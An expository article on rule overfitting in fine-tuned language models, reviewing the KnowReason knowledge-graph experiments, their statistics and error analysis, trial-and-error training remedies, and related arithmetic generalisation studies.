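# Rule overfitting in fine-tuned language models: why models reuse reasoning paths seen in training and fail on new rules

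## What it means for a language model to overfit a rule

Rule overfitting can occur when a language model is fine-tuned on worked reasoning. The model learns a general rule of inference, such as "a person born in a city is a citizen of that city's country", and then applies it to questions where the rule does not fit or where the model lacks the facts the rule needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *CHAIN-OF-KNOWLEDGE* after training models on questions built from a database of linked facts. Ordinary statistical overfitting means fitting a training sample so closely that predictions on new data get worse, whereas rule overfitting means applying a rule too widely, though the rule itself may be sound.

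### Training on worked answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until it predicts large amounts of ordinary text well, and the model learns most of what it can recall about people, cities and schools at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behaviour cloning, continues training on a smaller set of questions paired with reference responses. For reasoning tasks, the reference response usually contains a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps written out before the answer.

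Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define the SFT loss as an average over the training set. For a single question $x$ with a reference response $y$ of $T$ tokens, it comes to

$$-\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the response, $y_2$ the second, and so on. Each $P$ is the probability the model gives to a token after the question and the earlier reference tokens. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the reference response. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The response consists of a rationale followed by an answer, and the loss treats the tokens of both alike. Since rationales are normally much longer than answers,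 most of the training signal concerns how to write the steps. The loss does not depend on whether a step is true or whether the model had any way of knowing it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) maximises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ over responses that the model samples itself, while SFT minimises the loss above over expert demonstrations (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*). In reasoning experiments, the reward mostly depends on whether the final answer is right. Developers often run SFT first and then RL.

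### A citizen with no known birthplace

Researchers who work with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities, write a rule with its conclusion on the left and the facts it needs on the right:

$$CitizenOf(X,Y) \leftarrow BornIn(X,Z) \wedge CityOf(Z,Y)$$

An example of a rule is that X is a citizen of Y if X was born in Z and Z is a city in Y. Each required fact is one hop, so this is a two-hop rule. The steps a model writes when it applies the rule to a particular person form a reasoning path.

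Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on thousands of citizenship questions, every one with a reference answer that runs from birthplace to city to country, and then asks which country Ana may be a citizen of. The model knows which secondary school Ana attended, that the school is in Porto, and that Porto is a city in Portugal. It does not know Ana's birthplace. (For a language model, knowing a fact means no more than answering a direct question about it correctly.) A different rule fits the facts at hand:

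$$CitizenOf(X,Y) \leftarrow HighSchool(X,W) \wedge LocateIn(W,Z) \wedge CityOf(Z,Y)$$

People move, so neither rule is certain, and the question asks only where Ana *may* be a citizen. The school rule gives the answer Portugal. A model that has overfitted the birthplace rule writes that Ana was born in Seville, that Seville is in Spain, and that Ana is therefore a citizen of Spain. The model made up the birthplace, although the statement about Seville is true and the inference follows the trained pattern.

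The invented birthplace could also happen to be Porto. The final answer would then be right, and anyone who looked only at final answers would count it as a success.

### Why the loss leaves the rule open

In this example, the model could learn either "always start from the birthplace" or "start from the birthplace if it is available, and otherwise from the school". If every person in the training data has a known birthplace, both policies produce the same text for every training question. They give the same probability to every reference token, so their losses are equal, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change that. The losses differ once the data includes a person without a known birthplace whose reference answer starts from the school. A model that always starts from the birthplace gives the opening of that answer some small probability $p$, which adds $-\log p$ to its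 loss.

Testing the model on fresh questions from the same source does not break the tie either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those predictors can behave very differently elsewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use a standard bound to show how far a good training score reaches. If a rule takes $k$ bits to describe and fits $n$ independent training examples without a mistake, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on further examples from the same distribution is at most

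$$\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples will therefore err on fewer than 0.7 per cent of new ones, at 95 per cent confidence. This strong guarantee applies equally to "always start from the birthplace" and to the more careful policy, but it doesn't cover any questions about Ana.

When rules fit the training data equally well, training will pick the shorter one, according to Yang and colleagues. They define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the training inputs and has a shorter description. An idealised learner that always takes the shortest rule consistent with its data will miss the intended rule whenever a shortcut exists. In one of their toy cases, the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If training covers every string of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify,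 and a list of those two can be shorter than a procedure that counts. But the list wrongly rejects 000111. "Always start from the birthplace" is plausibly a shortcut too, because it leaves out the check on whether the birthplace is available.

Real training only approximates that learner. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained identically except for their random seed could perform equally well on ordinary held-out data but differently on stress tests, so chance plays some part in which rule a model learns. Pretraining may also have left a fine-tuned language model with a tendency to decline when it lacks a fact. The argument establishes that a model can overfit a rule and still get a perfect training score, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

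There is weak evidence that SFT can erode a model's habit of declining to answer. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that, after SFT, made up plausible answers to six of eight questions with false premises, where its base model would refuse. A fine-tuned model twice the size made up none. The test had only eight questions, scored by eye, but the behaviour closely resembles the invented birthplace.

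Worked solutions also usually show the path that succeeded without giving the reason for choosing it. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) call these unexplained choices "forks in the road". They tested their effect on problems where a model must compute one variable from a branching list of definitions. In one training set, the solutions ran forward from the start, so the first step was a choice between two branches with no stated reason for either. In the other, the solutions ran backward from the target, so there was no choice to make. Two small models trained on the backward solutions soon became nearly perfect. When trained on the forward solutions, the models grew more confident in whichever branch they took, right or wrong, and the chance that at least one of many sampled attempts would succeed rose and then fell.

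Nguyen and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained with RL, which fits the citizenship example. If every training question includes a birthplace, the policy "always start from the birthplace" earns as much reward as the alternative, so switching from SFT to RL does not by itself determine which rule the model learns. RL can penalize an invented birthplace only if a training question leads the model to invent one and its final answer is wrong.

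### Other failures that look similar

Rule overfitting is easy to confuse with instance memorisation, which means recalling the answer to a particular training example. A model that had only memorised its training set would fail on Bruno, a new person with a known birthplace. An overfitted model gets Bruno right because it has learned a general rule, but it also applies that rule to cases where it doesn't hold.

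A model can also memorise and generalise at the same time. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined small models trained on four-digit addition and two-hop questions with some wrong labels. The models reproduced the wrong labels but kept a working general mechanism. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), the small model Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower on newly written problems than on a popular benchmark, a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, yet it still solved more than half of the new problems. Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe models that apply a learned technique without checking that it suits the problem, and they call this a new form of memorisation, although it is much closer to rule overfitting.

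Sometimes the model lacks a fact it needs. If it doesn't know Ana's school either, or never learned that Porto is in Portugal, no rule would lead it to the answer, and it should say it doesn't know. Asking for each fact separately will usually show which one is missing. In an execution error, the model correctly starts from the school but then writes that Porto is in Spain, even though it gives the right country when asked directly.

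A subtler confound is length, because the birthplace route has two hops and the school route has three. A model that has only written two-hop chains might fail on Ana because of the extra step. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers, the standard network design for language models, to evaluate nested expressions by writing out every step. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent on workings within the training range of 595 tokens, 79.0 per cent on those up to a quarter longer, and 24.5 per cent on those between a quarter and a half longer. The library of functions was the same throughout. Testing the model on other three-hop questions, of a kind it has trained on, would show whether length or overfitting explains its failure on Ana. A related weakness is poor compositional generalisation, which means difficulty solving new combinations of parts learned separately. Such a model can give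 the school's location and the country Porto belongs to, but cannot combine the two facts.

Forgetting means that fine-tuning has damaged an ability the model used to have. Before fine-tuning, the model can answer Ana's question by reasoning from the school; afterwards it can't, even when prompted to. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a case of forgetting in which later, harmless fine-tuning erased a behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had put in place. An overfitted model, by contrast, may still use the school rule well once the prompt points to it, because its fault is in choosing which rule to use. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) similarly distinguishes overriding an unusual condition in a question from being unable to solve the question. In practice, forgetting and overfitting can overlap, and ruling out forgetting requires at least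 a comparison with the base model.

### Four tests and what they can prove

The most common test compares a model's accuracy on two sets of questions. The in-distribution (ID) set contains new questions that need only the rules, combinations and conditions present in training, like the question about Bruno. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set contains questions that need something absent from training, like the question about Ana. A model that has overfit a rule should score lower on the OOD set.

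Models may do worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions because those questions are harder, as Ana's is by one hop. Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 competition problems in two ways, one that kept the original method valid and one that broke it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 94.98 per cent on the first kind and 78.49 per cent on the second, but the second kind also required harder mathematics. The researchers read through 20 errors and attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's mistakes, and about 25 per cent of those made by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to memorised techniques and assumptions. Much of the gap was therefore probably unrelated to rule overfitting.

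The OOD questions can also be easier than the ID questions, which shrinks the gap or makes it negative even if the model is still overfitting. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained did score higher on the OOD set. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) shows performance outside the training domain dipping and then recovering as SFT continues, so a gap measured early in training may be gone later. A useful control is a second model trained on both kinds of question. If the first model scores 80 per cent on the ID set and 50 on the OOD set, and the second scores 80 and 55, then most of the first model's 30-point gap reflects difficulty, and only about 5 points come from the missing training.

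To get closer to the cause of a wrong answer, a reader or another model can label the first wrong step in the written reasoning, since later errors often follow from it. This can show that the model chose an unsuitable reasoning path rather than misremembered a fact on a suitable one. But some errors fit both labels. An invented birthplace is both a bad choice of rule and a false fact, and Zhang and colleagues count a false first fact as a fact error, so a count of "rule errors" can miss this central case. The percentage of mistakes that are rule errors can also mislead, because it depends on how many other mistakes the model makes. Ten rule errors are 50 per cent of twenty mistakes but 83 per cent of twelve, even if the model picks the wrong rule equally often. The method also relies on written steps, which may not match the computation that produced the answer.

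Researchers can test for a cause directly by removing selected training examples. They train two models that differ only in whether the training set contains, say, people without birthplaces whose answers start from the school. If only the model trained without those examples invents birthplaces, their absence caused the difference. Such evidence is scarcer than it should be, and Yu and colleagues warn that many conclusions about reasoning SFT remain correlational. A simpler version withholds whole rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tuned a model on 92 of 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes a similar method in linguistics, in which researchers filter a construction out of the training text and see whether the model recovers it from indirect evidence. A pretrained model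 may already have learned the rule, though, and fine-tuning without it does not erase it. Removal also doesn't show what the model does in place of the missing rule.

To test whether a model has overfit a rule, a researcher can check whether its wrong answer is the one the trained rule would have given. Ana's question doesn't give her birthplace, so the birthplace rule yields no definite answer. A usable version tells the model that Ana was born in Seville, that her school is in Porto, and that for this exercise citizenship depends on where the school is. Portugal is then the correct answer, Spain is the old rule's answer, and France would be some other mistake.

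Yang and colleagues ran a test of this type with planted shortcuts. In each of six constructions, a feature of the written steps coincided with the right answer throughout training, and the researchers broke this link at test time. The accuracy of the chain-of-thought models fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent, while between 69.7 and 99.3 per cent of their answers matched the planted feature, which random errors would not produce. The test needs questions with many possible answers, because when there are only two, every error matches the old rule.

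A weaker test reverses a trained association and measures only accuracy. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models trained on a 100-token vocabulary, with each token tied to one role, failed after the reversal, while models with larger vocabularies did not. *MatheMagic* (2025) gives models altered arithmetic problems and counts the answers that would be right in ordinary arithmetic, although the models had learned ordinary arithmetic before the study. Lin and colleagues counted answers that followed the old rule in models fine-tuned on a card game and a box-pushing puzzle.

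## Knowledge-graph questions and the origin of the term

In July 2024, Zhang and colleagues tried to teach language models to derive a new fact, such as a person's citizenship, from facts they had already learned. They mined rules from a large knowledge graph, turned the rules into worked questions, and fine-tuned two small open models on them. The models improved, but most did less well on questions whose rule was absent from training. Zhang and colleagues called the cause "rule overfitting" and tried to fix it with training answers that show one rule being abandoned and another tried.

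Researchers who mine rules from knowledge graphs already used a similar phrase with a different meaning. *Towards Learning Instantiated Logical Rules from Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a rule as overfitting if its precision on test data is less than a tenth of its quality on training data. Such a rule is a bad one that reflects a coincidence in the training graph, whereas the rules Zhang and colleagues had in mind can be good. Later work on related problems has mostly used other terms.

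### Mining rules from Wikidata

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of entity, relation and entity, as in (Porto, country, Portugal). Zhang and colleagues used Wikidata5M, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built in *KEPLER* from a July 2019 copy of the public database Wikidata. Wikidata5M has 4,594,485 entities, 822 relations and 20,624,575 triples. A third of the entities are people, which helps explain why many of the mined rules involve births, marriages, schools and jobs.

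The search for rules is mechanical. A program takes a triple that links A to B, follows each link from B to some C, and checks whether a third relation links A directly to C. If so, it has found one instance of a possible rule:

$$r_3(A,C) \leftarrow r_1(A,B) \wedge r_2(B,C)$$

The same three relations will turn up together for many other entities. Zhang and colleagues kept a rule only if it had at least 1,000 instances and a confidence above 0.6, where

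$$\text{confidence} = \frac{y}{x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of cases in which the facts on the right of the rule hold, and $y$ is the number of those in which the conclusion also holds. Suppose the graph has 10,000 people with a known birthplace in a known country. If 7,000 of them are citizens of that country, the birthplace rule has a confidence of 0.7 and is kept. If only 5,500 were, its confidence would be 0.55 and it would be dropped.

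A rule that passes at 0.6 can still be wrong in four cases out of ten, which is why the questions ask what *may* be true. The filter also let some odd rules through. One of the examples that Zhang and colleagues print is

$$CastMember(X,Y) \leftarrow OriginalLanguageOfFilm(X,Z) \wedge LanguageSpoken(Y,Z)$$

Taken literally, this rule means that every English speaker is in the cast of every English-language film. Such a rule seems unlikely to have a confidence above 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules may be unreasonable. This matters because part of their evidence depends on judging whether a model chose a reasonable rule.

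Longer rules come from joining short ones. Take the rule that a town X is in country Y if someone born in X is a citizen of Y:

$$Country(X,Y) \leftarrow PlaceOfBirth(Z,X) \wedge CountryOfCitizenship(Z,Y)$$

If another rule infers a person's citizenship from the country where they went to school, its two facts can replace the citizenship fact, and the result has three hops:

$$Country(X,Y) \leftarrow PlaceOfBirth(Z,X) \wedge EducatedIn(Z,W) \wedge Country(W,Y)$$

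One more replacement gives four hops, but each replacement lowers reliability. If two rules each hold 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both hold only 36 per cent of the time.

### Invented names and two test sets

A model that already knows a famous person's citizenship can answer a question about it without using any rule. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the entities with invented strings. A typical question is which country Anykid might be a citizen of. The reference answer is that Anykid may be a citizen of Vevedgta, because Anykid is on the team Cckqlvy, which is from Vevedgta.

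Anykid is an invented entity, so the models had to learn the supporting facts before being fine-tuned on the questions. Zhang and colleagues had a stronger language model write short descriptive paragraphs about each invented entity, in four versions, and continued pretraining their own models on that text. They mixed the worked questions into the same text to help the models retrieve the facts. They removed any question whose answer was a supporting fact for another question, because the models would otherwise have seen the answer during pretraining. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on the questions. The dataset is called KnowReason.

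A second version of KnowReason keeps the real names. To build it, Zhang and colleagues asked each model about the individual facts and made questions only from those it answered correctly, so each model has its own dataset.

The ID test set has questions whose reasoning paths occur in the training data, while the OOD test set has questions that need paths absent from it. In the invented-name version, each set has 603 questions, 201 for each rule length.

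A question built from one rule may also be answerable with another, which is a weakness in the design. Zhang and colleagues measured the lengths of the rules in their models' answers and found that the two models trained only on 2-hop rules used a 2-hop rule in every answer. Yet these models correctly answered between 12.9 and 14.9 per cent of the ID questions with three or four hops. They must have done so with shorter rules or by luck. A correct answer on the OOD set therefore doesn't prove that the model used an unfamiliar rule.

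### Scores after plain fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning on the questions, the models could hardly do the task. When told to think step by step, Mistral-7B scored 5.64 per cent on the ID set and 5.14 on the OOD set, and Llama3-8B scored 6.97 on both. Six worked examples in the prompt raised these figures by a point or two. Fine-tuning roughly doubled or tripled them, depending on which rule lengths the training data covered:

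| Model | Rule lengths in training | ID (%) | OOD (%) | Gap (points) | Gap on trained lengths only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 13.27 | 10.28 | 2.99 | −4.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 and 3 | 17.58 | 13.43 | 4.15 | 5.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 2, 3 and 4 | 17.08 | 17.41 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 14.76 | 10.12 | 4.64 | 3.98 |
| Llama3-8B | 2 and 3 | 16.75 | 16.42 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
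| Llama3-8B | 2, 3 and 4 | 19.07 | 16.09 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Five of the six gaps are in the direction expected from rule overfitting, and their mean is about 2.5 points. With real names, Mistral has a larger gap of 5.11 points (27.00 per cent against 21.89).

The last column compares the two sets only on the question lengths each model was trained on. A model trained only on 2-hop rules has never seen the rules behind the 3-hop and 4-hop questions in the ID set, so those questions are not in-distribution for that model, despite their label. With them excluded, the mean gap drops to 1.1 points and Mistral's 2-hop gap changes sign.

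All these scores are low, partly because of how the answers were scored. Many relations have several correct answers, and Zhang and colleagues found outputs with a suitable path and true facts that were marked wrong because they ended at a different entity from the reference. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. Vevedgta is the right answer in three of the six sample answers that Zhang and colleagues print, so a model that had only learned to name a common country might score above zero. The score for always guessing the most common answer would have been a useful comparison.

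### Are the gaps larger than chance?

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a large set of questions but tested it on a fairly small one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for this situation. If a model answers a fraction $p_1$ of one set correctly and $p_2$ of another, and each set has $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

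For Llama trained on all three lengths, $p_1$ is 0.1907, $p_2$ is 0.1609 and $n$ is 603, so the standard error is 2.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 3-point gap runs from about −1.3 to 7.3, which is compatible with either no overfitting or a good deal of it. Only two of the six gaps are distinguishable from zero by the same formula: Llama's 4.64 points with 2-hop training and, barely, Mistral's 4.15 with 2-hop and 3-hop training. The real-name gap of 5.11 points would also be just distinguishable from zero if those sets had about 600 questions each too.

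Even this understates the uncertainty, because the questions aren't independent. Several questions share each rule, and a model that can't use a rule will tend to miss all of them. The 603 ID questions cover 290 rules, while the 603 OOD questions cover only 105. The 2-hop OOD questions cover just 28 rules, with about seven questions for each. Miller studied such grouping on three benchmarks and found that accounting for it made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large. In the worst case for KnowReason, a model would get either all the questions on a rule right or none of them. If every rule also had the same number of questions, the standard error of Llama's 3-point gap would then be 4.3 points. The true standard error is presumably between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and at the upper end none of the six gaps would stand out from chance variation.

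All six comparisons use the same test questions, so a few unusually hard OOD rules would push every gap in the same direction. Averaging the gaps therefore reduces error less than it would if each comparison used different questions.

Zhang and colleagues also reported the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that scored best on the evaluation sets themselves, which inflates the scores. If five equally good checkpoints had independent errors of 1.5 points each, the one with the highest score would look about 1.7 points better than it is. The real effect is probably smaller, because checkpoints of the same model make many of the same mistakes. But it could still widen or narrow the gaps in score, which are only a few points. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of questions would have avoided this problem.

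### What went wrong first

The error analysis is considerably stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues took answers that were wrong and labelled the first faulty step in each:

| First error | ID failures (%) | OOD failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable rule | 34.78 | 63.15 |
| First supporting fact false | 38.89 | 23.27 |
| Second supporting fact false | 26.32 | 13.57 |

The share of failures that begin with the wrong rule is 28 points higher on the OOD set. Even if each set had only 50 labelled failures, the standard error of that difference would be just under 10 points. A small imbalance in the difficulty of the two sets could easily produce a 3-point gap in accuracy, but it would be unlikely to produce a 28-point difference in how failures begin.

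The plainly fine-tuned models failed on similar proportions of the two sets, 81 to 87 per cent of ID questions and 83 to 90 per cent of OOD questions, so the shares of failures can be compared. The models chose an unsuitable rule more often when the right rule was new. Whichever of these models the labels come from, an unsuitable rule was the first error on roughly 28 to 30 per cent of all ID questions and 52 to 57 per cent of all OOD questions.

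The gap in accuracy may be small because the facts behind the OOD questions seem to be easier to recall, which offsets much of the damage from choosing the wrong rule. On the ID set, Llama trained on all three lengths avoids a rule error on about 72 per cent of questions and gets 19.07 per cent right, so it answers about 27 per cent correctly when the rule is suitable. On the OOD set, it avoids a rule error on only 47 per cent but gets 16.09 per cent right, a success rate of 34 per cent. Comparing only final scores hides both the easier recall and the poorer choice of rules. This calculation is rough because it assumes that every right answer came from a suitable rule, but it fits what happened when Zhang and colleagues changed the training.

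The labels also have limits, because some of the false first facts may be inventions like Ana's birthplace. In one example, the model's output calls Ztgl the head coach of Mfqep, although Ztgl isn't a coach. The model may have followed a path from coach to team to country and made up the job that the path required. There could be many such cases, since false first facts were the most common error on the ID set and the second most common on the OOD set.

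An unsuitable rule is also not necessarily an overfitted one. Paths were labeled unreasonable without a check on whether the model had learned them in training. In the printed example of a rule error, the model is asked which country Nzwscwm is from. It replies that Nzwscwm is itself a country, then infers that it is from Vevedgta. This error could come from misapplying a trained pattern or from simple confusion.

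Models find it hard to choose among many rules even without fine-tuning. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) put invented rules such as "entering a forest sets an entity on fire" directly into the prompt. When the prompt held only the rules a question needed, three large models answered between 74 and 90 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy was lower with a pool of 100 rules and lower again with 1,000, where GPT-5.5 averaged 73 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 78. These models had no training on the benchmark, so their difficulty comes from finding the relevant rule among many. Some of the rule errors on KnowReason may have the same cause. Overfitting has to explain the additional errors on the OOD set, about 25 per 100 questions.

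The results by rule length are a further hint that models favour what they have practised. After training on 2-hop rules only, all the models' answers used two hops. After training on all three lengths, only 47.2 per cent did, and the rest used three or four. (The figures for training on two and three hops add up to 111 per cent, so at least one of them is a misprint.) Zhang and colleagues observed that models trained on longer rules took longer routes even where a short one was available. When 4-hop rules were added to the training data, Llama's score on 2-hop OOD questions fell from 19.40 to 10.45 per cent, although its score on 2-hop ID questions rose by a point. The OOD figure is based on only 201 questions and 28 rules, so the drop is suggestive at best.

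### Training answers that change course

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy they call trial and error, which changes the reference answers. Suppose the question is which country Liose might be from. The answer starts with a rule that leads from a person's school to a country. The facts needed for that rule aren't available, so the answer states that Liose's place of education is uncertain and that this path won't work. It then uses a rule that goes through the person's spouse, for which the facts are known: Ari is Liose's spouse, Ari was born in Zhww, and Zhww is in Vevegde. The answer concludes that Liose may be a citizen of Vevegde. If the spouse had also been unknown, the procedure would have tried further rules until one worked.

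The model learns to produce the whole text, including the dead end. At test time, the prompt includes an instruction to back up and try another path if the model lacks a supporting fact. No outside program checks the facts, so the model has to detect when one is missing.

In principle, trial and error addresses the cause of the problem, because the training data now contains cases like Ana's, where always inventing a birthplace raises the loss.

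The printed samples do not all follow this principle. In one, the question asks for a country, but the rejected rule leads to an official language. A military branch is listed as the missing fact, but it belongs to the rule that the answer then uses successfully. Another sample has no dead end. If many of the training answers were like these, the models were learning to produce backtracking phrases that were only loosely connected to whether a fact was missing.

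The scores nonetheless moved in the right direction. Changes here are relative to plain fine-tuning on the same rule lengths:

| Model | Rule lengths in training | ID (%) | Change | OOD (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 10.28 | −2.99 | 12.94 | +2.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 and 3 | 20.07 | +2.49 | 21.56 | +8.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 2, 3 and 4 | 18.57 | +1.49 | 21.39 | +3.98 |
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 14.59 | −0.17 | 15.92 | +5.80 |
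| Llama3-8B | 2 and 3 | 16.58 | −0.17 | 21.39 | +4.97 |
| Llama3-8B | 2, 3 and 4 | 19.24 | +0.17 | 19.24 | +3.15 |

OOD accuracy rose in every case, by 4.8 points on average, while average ID accuracy hardly changed. This is better evidence than the original gaps, because the OOD questions were the same before and after, so their difficulty can't explain the rise. A general improvement in recall or fluency should also have raised ID accuracy. The individual changes are still noisy. Llama's rise from 16.42 to 21.39 per cent has a standard error of about 2.3 points, treating the two scores as independent. Comparing the two models question by question would probably reduce the standard error, while accounting for questions that share rules would increase it.

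After trial-and-error training, OOD accuracy equals or exceeds ID accuracy in all six cases. If the two sets were equally hard, eliminating overfitting would make the scores equal but would not raise OOD accuracy above ID accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the OOD questions are easier in some other respect, such as recall of the facts. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, but their accuracy of 5 to 7 per cent was too low to reveal much about relative difficulty. If the OOD questions are easier, the plain gaps of 2 or 3 points understate the overfitting.

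The results on the real-name version are much less encouraging. Mistral's OOD score rose from 21.89 to 22.22 per cent, a difference of about two questions if there were 600, while its ID score fell from 27.00 to 21.33. The gap closed, but almost entirely because the model got worse on familiar rules. Zhang and colleagues generously describe this as reduced dependence on rules and better OOD performance. They also compared the trial-and-error model with the original Mistral on four general benchmarks. It gained 1.1 to 1.6 points on three of them and lost 2.8 on the fourth, a set of hard school science questions. That comparison didn't include plain fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the dead ends helped.

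### Backtracking or variety

Besides including dead ends, trial-and-error answers are longer than plain ones and often show two rules for a single question. They also usually state the rule in general form, while plain answers only apply it. The test prompt differs too. Zhang and colleagues changed all of these together, so any of them could have raised the OOD scores.

The best evidence for backtracking comes from an experiment on logic proofs. In *Learn from Failure*, An, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 to prove theorems in a simple logic of "and", "or" and "implies", with the proof checker Lean verifying each step. They trained on 109,887 theorems and tested on 1,000 whose proofs were longer than any in training, so the test was OOD only in length and used familiar logical rules. A model trained on proofs that included failed attempts and instructions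 to back up proved 88.7 per cent of the test theorems, compared with 59.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct steps alone.

However, that second model had no way to recover from a wrong step. When An and colleagues gave models trained only on correct steps an external search program to do the backtracking, the best setting reached 88.4 per cent, but it made 72 per cent more calls to Lean. So most of the benefit seems to come from being able to backtrack at all. Learning from the content of failures also mattered. When the failed steps stayed in the training text but the model wasn't trained to produce them, success was 75.6 per cent.

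Length alone did not help in that experiment, where training proofs with longer records of trial and error lowered the rate to 72.4 per cent. This makes it less likely that the KnowReason models gained from longer answers as such, but it leaves open whether they gained from seeing more rules. The tasks also differ in an important way. A prover gets the state of the proof from Lean after every step, and logic determines whether it has reached a dead end, whereas a model answering a question about Liose gets no such feedback and must judge whether it knows where Liose went to school.

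*ICPRL* (2026), which studies models that learn physical tasks through repeated attempts, also gives some support for backtracking. Models trained on records of several attempts did worse on the first try than models trained on immediate successes, but better by the tenth. Both groups had the same number of training samples, though a record of several attempts contains more material. The first group appears to have learned to use earlier failures. Here too, the models could see the result of each attempt.

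Other results suggest that varied training data helps. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematical reasoning that ended in wrong answers and did not have to include a correction. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.48 per cent on mathematics, against 53.51 when trained on an equal amount of correct reasoning. On general reasoning tests outside mathematics, it scored 66.19 against 51.44. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the wrong solutions, which slows the fitting of narrow patterns. Learning to recover from errors can't explain the gain if the training text contains no recoveries.

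Training data may not need to include failed attempts. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong attempts in a training set with additional, distinct correct ones, and results on general reasoning tasks were similar. If KnowReason behaves like these datasets, showing several successful rules for each question might help as much as including dead ends. *Reasoning by Exploration* (2025) does this for knowledge graphs. Its training data includes every path to the answer below a certain length, on the grounds that showing only the shortest one discourages exploration and limits generalisation.

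The variety of rules in the training data is a serious alternative explanation for the gains on KnowReason. The odd training samples make it more plausible, since even a garbled failed attempt shows the model an extra rule. Two more training sets would help to test this. Both would contain the same rules and the same amount of text per question, but in one the first rule would fail because the model lacks a fact, and in the other both rules would succeed. If only the models trained on failures stopped inventing facts, the gains could be attributed to backtracking. Researchers could also ask a model directly for the fact when it abandons a path, to check how often it really lacks that fact.

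In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) reward a model for getting the intermediate steps right on its own attempts, which neither of these remedies does. Working with medical questions, they combine SFT with reinforcement learning whose reward comes from the path in the graph as well as the final answer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on chains of one to three hops and tested it on chains of four and five, so their test also concerns longer chains. On KnowReason, such a reward could penalise an invented birthplace even when it happened to lead to the right country.

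## Addition and multiplication with parts of the training data left out

A model that answers a KnowReason question has to choose a rule and recall the facts the rule needs, and it can be hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from the rule or the facts. Arithmetic requires very little recall. One rule covers every sum, each question has a single right answer, and researchers can list all the possible questions (10,000 for adding two numbers below 100) and decide which ones the model sees in training. Arithmetic is therefore a good test of whether a model has learned a general rule or relies on training examples that resemble the question.

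### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents a calculation as a graph. Each number in the working is a node, and arrows lead to it from the numbers used to produce it. To find 7 × 49, long multiplication begins with 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. It then takes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the carried 6 to get 34, and puts 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The graph's depth is its longest chain of dependent steps, and its width is roughly how many values the calculation must keep track of at once. Both grow with the number of digits.

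Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on new questions of the same sizes (ID) but fell sharply on questions with deeper or wider graphs (OOD). Fine-tuning on written steps, which list the nodes of the graph in order, failed in the same way. Dziri and colleagues also tried training for much longer, because small networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data (grokking). One run went through the data 60 times and cost $50,000, but OOD accuracy did not improve.

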